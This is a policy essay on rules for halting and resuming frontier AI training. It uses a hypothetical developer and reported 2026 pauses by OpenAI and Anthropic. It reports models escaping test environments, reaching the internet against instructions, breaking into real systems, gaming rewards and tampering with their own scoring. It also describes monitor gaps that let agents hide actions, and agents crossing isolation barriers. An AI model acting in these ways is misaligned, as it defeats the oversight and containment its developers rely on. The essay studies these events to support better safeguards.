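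Security research has the same problem more severely, because a model that gets better at finding holes in its developer's defences can also find them in other people's. A developer under pressure may also relabel ordinary work. If the rule exempts "safety research", a manager who wants to continue an RL run need only add some honesty tests and call the whole run alignment work. An outsider would have to judge the researchers' intentions to prove otherwise.

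OpenAI's approach in August avoided part of this difficulty. The company gave safety work priority access to its new, more secure environments, but still required that work to meet the new security standard before resuming. A halt-and-resume rule could likewise exempt safety research from the halt while still requiring it to meet security requirements.

The exemption would still need a limit that doesn't depend on the purpose of the research. One candidate is a capability cap, which would bar exempt work from producing a model stronger than those the company already had. This would address the right risk, but capability is hard to measure from outside. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed basing industry-wide limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief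 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore use exempt RL runs to make a model much better at reasoning while its perplexity barely changed. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

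A cap on computing is easier to check, because a reviewer can compare the data centre's scheduling records with its electricity use. But the rule would need to limit each training run as well as the total. Suppose Lowfield has 100,000 AI chips and may use 5 per cent of them for exempt work. Over four weeks, those 5,000 chips would provide about 3.4 million chip-hours, as much as a training run on 10,000 chips for two weeks. Even with both limits, a small run might produce a valuable improvement.

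The easiest limit to verify is a ban on changing the weights. On the first day of the halt, a reviewer could watch the company compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single number in the file. If a later calculation gave the same code, the reviewer could confirm that the model was unchanged without seeing the weights. Researchers could still test the model, improve its monitoring and study its inner workings. They could not train it to behave better, which is a serious drawback if bad behaviour caused the halt.

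A rule could also allow some training if it kept the results out of use. The company would work in an isolated cluster, training only small models or making small changes to existing ones, and the new weights would stay there until the halt ended. The reviewer could compare the weights' fingerprints to check that none had reached customers or staff. But researchers would still learn which methods worked and could use them in the next big run, so such an exemption can delay the benefit to capabilities but probably can't remove it.

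### Total and partial halts

A total halt would stop training, testing, internal use and public access for every model the rule covers. It would prevent the company from creating stronger weights and the models from acting. Existing weights would still need separate protection. The company would lose its revenue from those models, its customers would lose a service they might depend on, and safety researchers would lose the evidence they need.

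OpenAI's partial halt stopped the riskiest work but sacrificed much less than a full halt would have, and the company could begin restoring useful work almost at once. However, a developer that stops only RL can use the idle chips for pretraining, and may come out of the halt with a stronger base model than it would otherwise have had. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. A rule meant to prevent the creation of more valuable weights would still have to stop both RL and pretraining, at least for models as strong as the one the developer cannot yet protect.

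Partial halts are also harder to verify. A reviewer could confirm from the electricity supply that a developer had shut down all its computing, but checking a partial halt requires finding out what each group of chips is doing and whether the rule permits it. OpenAI's announcements gave outsiders little information to check against, since they did not say how small "smaller-scale" training was. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of the break-in. However, OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period ended before the halt began, so their analysis could not establish whether OpenAI had stopped the work it said it had.

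A partial halt is easier to check if it has few conditions. If Lowfield kept its only copy of the new model in an isolated cluster, left the weights unchanged and stopped training any model at least as strong, the reviewer would need to check the list of copies, the model's fingerprint and the scheduling records for the training chips. The reviewer could probably do this within a few days.

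## How long halts last and how they end

Lowfield's halt lasted 24 days because the repair took 19 and the security firm needed another five to test it. The policy set a condition, and the halt ended when the firm confirmed that Lowfield had met it. A rule could instead end a halt on a fixed date, or set a minimum period and then a condition.

### A date, a condition, or both

If Lowfield's policy had imposed a fixed halt of two weeks, training would have restarted on 12 April, five days before the repair was ready. A six-week halt would have lasted until 10 May, 18 days after the firm signed. A fixed end date is easy to check and lets a developer plan, but whoever sets it has to guess how long the repair will take.

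If a halt ends when a condition is met, nobody has to guess its length in advance, but the developer may never meet the condition. If the policy had required SL5, which RAND judged impossible in 2024, Lowfield would have stopped for years. The reviewer might also need evidence that no longer exists, such as access logs lost to a software fault. Somebody would eventually have to choose between continuing the halt indefinitely, deleting the model, and changing the condition.

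Changing the condition is the easiest way for a developer to end a halt, so this is the failure to watch for. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before announcing that it had put the standard into effect. A condition can also weaken without a change in wording if the people who apply it become more lenient. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from its RL environments, the sets of tasks, tools and scoring in which a model trains. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

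Under a minimum period followed by a condition, the halt lasts for whichever takes longer. If *m* is the minimum, *b* the time to build what is missing and *c* the time to confirm it, the length is

max(*m*, *b* + *c*)

Lowfield would still have restarted on 22 April with a two-week minimum, but a six-week minimum would have delayed the restart until 10 May. The minimum takes some pressure off the reviewer, since rushing the sign-off in the third week would gain the developer nothing. It doesn't help if the condition for restarting is vague or impossible to meet.

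### The halts of 2026

| Halt | Cause | What stopped | Announced length | Actual length | Resume condition | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty RL environments | Changes to those environments | None published | About a month | Each repaired environment passes a new review | Anthropic |
| US government, June | A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None published | 18 days | None published | Commerce Department |
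| OpenAI, by July | A model trained for long tasks escaped its test environment | Staff access to that model | None published | Not published | New tests and better monitoring | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Models broke into real systems during tests | Higher-risk RL on unreleased models | None published | "Several weeks" for most of it | A monitor in place, or a manual review | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in and evidence about Astra | Some RL, some tool use, some Astra work | None published | Two weeks for some RL, longer for other work | Stronger safeguards, checked workload by workload | OpenAI |
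| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | RL and internal use of frontier models | No end date | 11 days | Repairs after test attacks, and better monitoring | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard for the next model | Pretraining of that model | At least six weeks | Unfinished at the end of November | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Anthropic |

The April entry is a freeze on changes, not strictly a halt, but it had a clear condition for resuming and is useful for comparison. The developer judged its own readiness in every case except June, when the government judged it without publishing its criteria.

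### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the Commerce Department intervened on 12 June. Mythos 5 was the stronger model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the order required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. It therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to John's *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls* (2026), the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

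Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that similar requests worked on less powerful models, including its competitors'. The Council on Foreign Relations called the government's national security concerns "undefined".

The government relaxed the order in late June to let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who should not have it. He also said publicly that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls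 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fable 5 went back to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted American organisations.

NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal. So outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, the government came to think it less serious, or the two sides reached a bargain. The government, which decided when to end the halt, was independent of the developer, unlike the decision-makers in the year's other halts. But another company that received such an order would learn very little from this one about how to get it lifted.

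The suspension also had little to do with theft. It concerned who could use the models, and the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, where a thief who broke in would still have found them.

### Anthropic's summer pause

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems during three hacking tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic stopped hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

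Although the incidents happened in tests, Anthropic paused training because it suspected that the models had picked up some of the behaviour during training. Fortune (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem, because a model can learn to win its reward by cheating. Anthropic had tried to measure the effect by training a model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than it had before that training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

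This is fairly good evidence that faulty environments can cause such behaviour, but weaker evidence about what caused the summer's incidents. Anthropic said it did not think cheating was the only cause.

To restart its tests, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Reinforcement learning (RL) needed a modified version, because a model that trains under a monitor may learn to evade it. By 31 August this version was running in the higher-risk environments and most RL had resumed. Some environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an updated classifier.

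Anthropic had already tried to clean up its environments in April, when it froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the system. It had been producing environments faster than it could vet them, and it had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, and each of these had to be repaired and pass a new review before it could enter another run.

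Anthropic began a company-wide security drive in the same month. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off pretraining and RL. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is the closest thing in 2026 to a published security condition for resuming work, although Anthropic did not say what the criteria were.

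Anthropic wrote of the drive that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those that outside organisations ran. A team could meet all the drive's criteria while a badly configured test on somebody else's computers gave a model access to the internet. A resume condition covers only the weaknesses people thought of when they wrote it, so a developer can meet it in full and still be exposed.

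### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's third halt of the year ended after 11 days. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed RL and internal use of those models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

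Counting back 11 days puts the start of the halt at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI trained for another 18 days before stopping. That date may be a typo for 20 September.

OpenAI used the halt to attack its own systems. Its test agents found flaws in its remaining internet connections and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They also escaped their isolated environments and moved between systems. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its networks, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down.

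In the statement The Tribune carried, the company said only that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors could detect. This may be a reasonable standard for resuming work, since nobody can show that a complex network has no flaws, but it depends heavily on the monitors.

Outside evidence about the monitors was mixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published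 their findings on 22 October.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. In Lowfield's case, the security firm repeated its attack after the repair and signed before training restarted. Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times mentions either step in OpenAI's case, so although the public has good reason to believe that OpenAI repaired a good deal, it has little basis for judging whether that was enough.

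### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Anthropic's last halt of the year is the closest to a rule about security. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to the announcement, which *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full, Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models "than we had at that time". The main purposes of the delay were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted it, nor any credible concern that one had occurred.

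Model weights are easiest to protect at this point because they don't exist yet. If Anthropic had found its security inadequate after finishing pretraining, it would have had to guard valuable weights while fixing its security.

Anthropic has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is better evidence of effort than of safety, because it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, including improving its RL environments and pretraining data and assessing new algorithms, and it plans to move more of its research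 into secure clusters.

Anthropic's delay will last until at least January, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that releases will wait until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse.

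Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. These figures assume that rivals keep working at full speed and that the finished model is delayed by the full six weeks. Anthropic might recover some of the time if its staff prepare a better run while they wait.

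A commenter, Archimedes, replied to StanislavKrym's post by asking whether the pause was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be ready to use its computing power for the later stages of training, so a gap before the next pretraining run would be normal. Another commenter answered that a false claim this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. A third pointed out that Anthropic had moved researchers off capabilities work, which a natural gap would not explain.

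The staff moves are the best evidence that the delay is real. But they don't show how long the company would have put off pretraining anyway. To work that out, outsiders would need the company's earlier schedules and computing records. METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, could in principle examine both.

Other critics accept that the delay is real but doubt that it is the right kind of measure. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar answered Amodei's essay with "Laws are better". Amodei regards a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objected that Amodei does not explain how the company would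 find this out.

That objection also applies to the shorter delay. Amodei names no security level, test or outside judge in the passage announcing it, so a reader in January can see whether Anthropic has resumed but can't tell whether it has met its own standard.

### Fixed waiting periods

Anthropic adopted a different kind of delay at the same time, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the arrangement as experimental. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker.

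Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running out of control.

The simple calculation in the table shows why the comparison fits. It gives the number of model generations a company could complete in a year if each generation helps to develop the next and this work can begin only when the wait is over.

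| Time to develop a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

If a generation takes 16 weeks, a 14-day wait slows the company by about a tenth. If AI cuts the work to four weeks, the same wait slows it by a third, and a 90-day wait slows it by about three-quarters. Under a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four generations a year, however fast its research became. Under a 14-day wait it could complete up to 26, so the wait would barely limit the number. Amodei accordingly claims only that the shorter wait is enough to stop a new model from starting on its successor at once, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

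The real effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because researchers could carry on with the previous model while they waited.

Anthropic's waiting period, like any fixed one, ends on schedule even if testers find a serious problem the day before, unless the company decides to stop for some other reason. Amodei's legal version would let a qualified agency extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker. If the agency did nothing, the developer could go ahead and use the model in research, whereas under a halt-and-resume rule work stays stopped if nobody acts.

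### How long a halt is likely to take

A realistic estimate of how long a halt will last starts from the work remaining when it begins. The rough figures below combine the experience of 2026 with review times that seem plausible for a reviewer who already knows the company.

| What is missing | Time to build | Time to confirm | Likely halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to a few known flaws | 1 to 3 weeks | About a week | 2 to 4 weeks |
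| Better security across the company | 2 to 3 months | About a month | 3 to 4 months |
| A standard like ASL-3, with many controls already in place | About 7 months | About a month | 8 months |
| SL5, without earlier preparation | Years | No established method | Years |

These estimates assume that the repair works the first time. If each round of repair takes three weeks, each test takes one week, and the developer has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test, the halt will last eight weeks on average and more than twelve weeks in one case out of eight. A developer can shorten the halt by letting the reviewer test each repair as soon as it is ready.

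None of the completed halts of 2026 with a published length lasted much more than a month. A developer can repair and test a good deal in that time, but it cannot move up one of RAND's security levels unless it has already done most of the work. So a developer's claim to have fixed particular faults during a halt of a few weeks is believable, but a claim to have reached a higher level without that earlier work should raise suspicion. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September belongs in the first row of the table.

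Anthropic's six weeks are easier to defend by this measure because they add to a security effort that began in April. By January the company will have been working on security for about nine months. Whether that is enough depends on which attackers it means to stop. If they include the best intelligence agencies, January is almost certainly too early.

A strict rule is awkward when security upgrades are slow. If the policy requires SL4 and the developer is at SL2 when the halt is triggered, a halt that follows the rule might last well over a year, and everyone involved will know this from the start. The developer could avoid much of the delay by starting the slow security work before any model needs it, or by moving one model into a small secure cluster and confirming that cluster's security first.

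### Resuming in stages

Most of the developers' halts in 2026 ended gradually. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its workloads one at a time and restarted each when it was safe. Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning but kept some environments off. OpenAI had also paused internal use of the long-task model earlier in the summer, then restored only limited access to it. According to OpenAI, the model had spent an hour finding a hole in its test environment so that it could post its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on the company's internal chat.

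Restarting in stages saves a lot of work. Suppose ten projects need repairs that take one week for the first, two for the second, and so on up to ten. If all of them wait for the last repair, the company loses 100 project-weeks. If each restarts when its own repair is ready, it loses 55. The early restarts also provide evidence about whether the repairs work, and a new monitor that fails on a small run will do less damage than one that fails on the largest.

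Approving projects one by one saves time only if the projects are separate. In OpenAI's September tests, agents moved between systems and found ways to communicate across the barriers meant to isolate them. A reviewer who had approved ten environments individually could have missed a route that ran through two of them. Each approval therefore has to cover the project's connections to systems already running.

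It also becomes hard to tell when a halt is over. Once nine of ten halted projects have restarted, the last is probably the most dangerous, and its team will have watched everyone else go back to work. A rule could address this by listing every halted activity on the first day, with the condition for restarting it, and requiring the reviewer to approve each one separately. The list would then show what was still halted and why.

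### Safety cases

On 28 September, during its third halt of the year, OpenAI proposed a more demanding condition. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for years. OpenAI's proposal applies them to training, before there is a system to deploy.

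A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For Lowfield, the main claim might be that no criminal gang could steal the new model during the next training run. This would depend on four smaller claims: that the weights exist only in one cluster (supported by an inventory), that no one person can copy them (a red team's failed attack), that traffic leaving the cluster is too slow for a quick theft (a measurement of the link), and that no intruder is already inside (a search of the logs). If ten days of logs are missing, the reviewer can see which claim is weak and what else would have to make up for it.

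OpenAI's guidelines are mainly about models that misbehave, so their three technical subjects are alignment training, containment and monitoring. A case about theft would need more on staff, buildings and outside attackers, but the same review procedure would suit both. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the group that wrote the case must write a dissent report with any flaws they find in it and their own estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

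The veto makes it harder for an enthusiastic majority to approve a run with little scrutiny. But every veto holder works for OpenAI, and the guidelines, as described here, give auditors access to check the case but no veto. A halt-and-resume rule could use the same procedure and also require the outside reviewer's agreement.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. Engineers can test a wing until it breaks and learn what load the next one will bear, but a red team that fails to get past this year's defences learns less about what next year's model could do to them. A safety case may also persuade reviewers simply because it is long. The dissent report is a sensible protection against this, provided its author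 has enough time and nothing to fear from the training team.

OpenAI published the guidelines three days before it resumed training, while it was still putting them into practice. The press accounts of the restart describe test attacks and repairs but mention no safety case.

After work resumes, the guidelines also require training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and the company must have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a previously unknown security flaw, undermines the case. Lowfield's signature of 22 April came with no such provision. If an engineer had discovered in May a second way to copy the weights, the firm's finding would have been out of date, but the policy would have let training continue until a new trigger opened another four-week window.

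## Whether developers will keep the rule

Lowfield kept its promise and stopped training for 24 days. Suppose it has a rival, Highmoor, whose best model is about three months behind Lowfield's. Highmoor's policy doesn't require a halt, and it kept training throughout those 24 days. When Lowfield's testers next report a dangerous ability, some Lowfield managers will argue that stopping again would only help Highmoor.

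### The argument against halting alone

The managers argue that rivals will continue when Lowfield stops, so Lowfield will lose its lead and the world will be no safer. When METR introduced responsible scaling policies in 2023, it warned that they could even increase risk if cautious developers slowed down and incautious ones did not. Holden Karnofsky quotes this warning in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from February 2026.

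The events of 2026 mostly support the claim that rivals continue when one developer pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training over the summer, but each was responding to break-ins by its own models, and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

Companies sometimes copy each other's safety practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for slower development in September and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. But admitting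 evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping a training run. President Trump rejected the slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI, so a developer that halts can't count on either government to stop its rivals.

Whether Lowfield loses its lead depends on how long it stops. In the table, an American rival is three months behind and a Chinese rival is nine months behind, based on the gaps that Amodei gave when he announced Anthropic's delay. The table is calculated on the assumption that the rival keeps up a steady pace and that a halt delays the developer by its full length.

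| Length of halt | Position against a rival three months behind | Position against a rival nine months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days, like OpenAI's in September | 2.6 months ahead | 8.6 months ahead |
| 24 days, like Lowfield's | 2.2 months ahead | 8.2 months ahead |
| 8 months, to reach a standard like ASL-3 | 5 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| 2 years, to reach a much higher level | 21 months behind | 15 months behind |

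One short halt would leave Lowfield in front, although four of them in a year would use up its lead over Highmoor.

A halt over security can also protect a developer's lead. Suppose a Chinese developer nine months behind could catch up at once by stealing Lowfield's next model. A 24-day halt shortens Lowfield's lead by about 9 per cent, so it is worthwhile against this rival if it lowers the chance of the theft by more than 9 percentage points. If Highmoor would never steal a model, Lowfield just loses 24 days against it by halting. Lowfield's managers may therefore resist a halt that their own government would welcome.

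The claim that the world would be no safer is the weakest of the three. If Lowfield and Highmoor each have a 20 per cent chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves in a given year, and the two risks are independent, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one of them loses a model. If halts and repairs cut Lowfield's risk to 5 per cent, the combined risk falls to 24 per cent. The improvement would be smaller if a thief who needs only one such model turned to Highmoor instead. Lowfield's halt therefore does the most good when its model is well ahead of any other that thieves could target.

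A halt by the leading developer may also slow its rivals. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a leader that pauses gives rivals less to catch up with and less to copy.

The argument is strong against a halt of a year or more and weak against one of a few weeks. This is a difficulty for a halt-and-resume rule, because a developer that adopts one doesn't know how long a halt will last.

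### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic would not train more capable models until it had the safeguards its existing models required. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic amended the policy in April but did not restore the promise. It now publishes a roadmap of planned safety improvements and reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review.

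Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that the company would not have helped anyone by stopping training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the policy rewrite, gave a longer defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself, not the company.

Karnofsky's main reason was how long a pause might last. People generally took the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models reached the next thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that the models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time except by pausing, "potentially for years", or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He did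 not think Anthropic should slow down that much while others continued.

A pause might still be worthwhile if it persuaded governments to act. Karnofsky doubted that it would, because he expected Anthropic to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where it could neither make a good case that the risk from its models was low nor convince people that it was high. He wrote that more than nine months after applying ASL-3 safeguards, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk those safeguards addressed was high, even though it had run a well-resourced randomised trial. He thought people would mostly see a company that halted in those circumstances as crying wolf. He did not rule out a unilateral pause to sound the alarm in some future situation, but he did not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

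This objection applies directly to a rule that requires confirmation, because such a rule stops work even when nobody can prove the danger. Its supporters would reply that the halt is meant to protect the weights while the question is open, whether or not it persuades anyone else. That reply is convincing for a halt of weeks, but a developer could spend years unable to confirm that it is secure.

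Karnofsky also thought that a distant target gave the company bad incentives. ASL-3 had been demanding but achievable, and he credited the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak and expanding its security staff. The next level was so daunting that the urgency disappeared. Staff could either gamble on drastic measures that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He also questioned the emphasis on protecting model weights, which may have drawn effort away from the many small repairs that make a company more secure overall.

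Karnofsky expected anger from people who fear that AI companies will do the wrong thing under pressure and so want them to bind themselves as tightly as possible. These critics think a pledge to pause matters only when keeping it hurts the company. By that standard, Anthropic's pledge was never binding, because the company dropped it when its leaders could see that keeping it would soon hurt.

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, and had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. He writes that he would have argued for a much less ambitious policy at the start if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable.

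As critics say, the pledge did not bind Anthropic, but it changed the company's behavior while the required safeguards were feasible. Nine months after Anthropic became free to continue, it still delayed pretraining its next model. The main loss was to outsiders, who can no longer tell in advance what would make the company stop.

### Halting only if rivals accept the same rule

A developer that doesn't want to halt alone can make its promise conditional. METR's 2023 page, as Karnofsky quotes it, suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling if it believed other companies' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

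This clause discourages developers from continuing, since few chief executives would want to sign such a statement. Karnofsky now thinks the wording relied too much on tests showing clearly when a model had become dangerous, and on policymakers being readier to act than they have been. A developer whose test results were unclear could truthfully say that it did not know whether its scaling was safe, and the clause does not cover that case.

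It would make more sense for Lowfield to require that Highmoor has accepted the same rule than to require that it stop on the same day. Lowfield halted because one of its engineers could copy the new model without anyone else's help, and if Highmoor has no such flaw, it has no reason to stop. Lowfield would still lose 24 days because of its flaw, but Highmoor would run the same risk of having to halt, and the company with better security would gain time on the other. Competition would then give both a reason to start the slow security work early.

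Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If Lowfield will adopt the rule only after Highmoor has, and Highmoor only after Lowfield has, neither will adopt it. The companies could avoid this by signing an agreement that takes effect for all of them once every company named in it has signed. But that gives each company a veto. A developer outside the group, perhaps in another country, also gives all of them an excuse to leave.

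A condition based on the developer's lead, like the one Semafor described, is easier for one developer to adopt alone but harder to check. Lowfield can only guess at Highmoor's unreleased models. It would also have to judge whether a three-month lead is "significant", and if it decided that it was, it would have to stop its own training.

Agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk, because antitrust law restricts deals that limit what rivals produce. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addressed that risk less than two months after Amodei's call for a slowdown. A law that imposed the same rule on every developer would largely avoid the antitrust risk.

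### Pachocki's common limits

Developers could instead agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they have met a shared condition. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed this on 22 November 2026 in his essay "Perplexity and Intelligence". He wants limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Reuters reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal.

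Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its perplexity is calculated from these probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Over *N* tokens, the logarithm of its perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. The formula e^(−*L*) converts a score back into a probability, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

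OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores and abilities in the table come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The probabilities follow from the formula, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

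| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason productively step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative work in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answer long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

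Small improvements in prediction came with large changes in ability, and Pachocki stressed that it had not been obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The best argument for his measure is that a limit of 0.70 would stop developers before an ability that nobody had predicted could appear, whereas a policy based on dangerous abilities works only if testers know what to look for.

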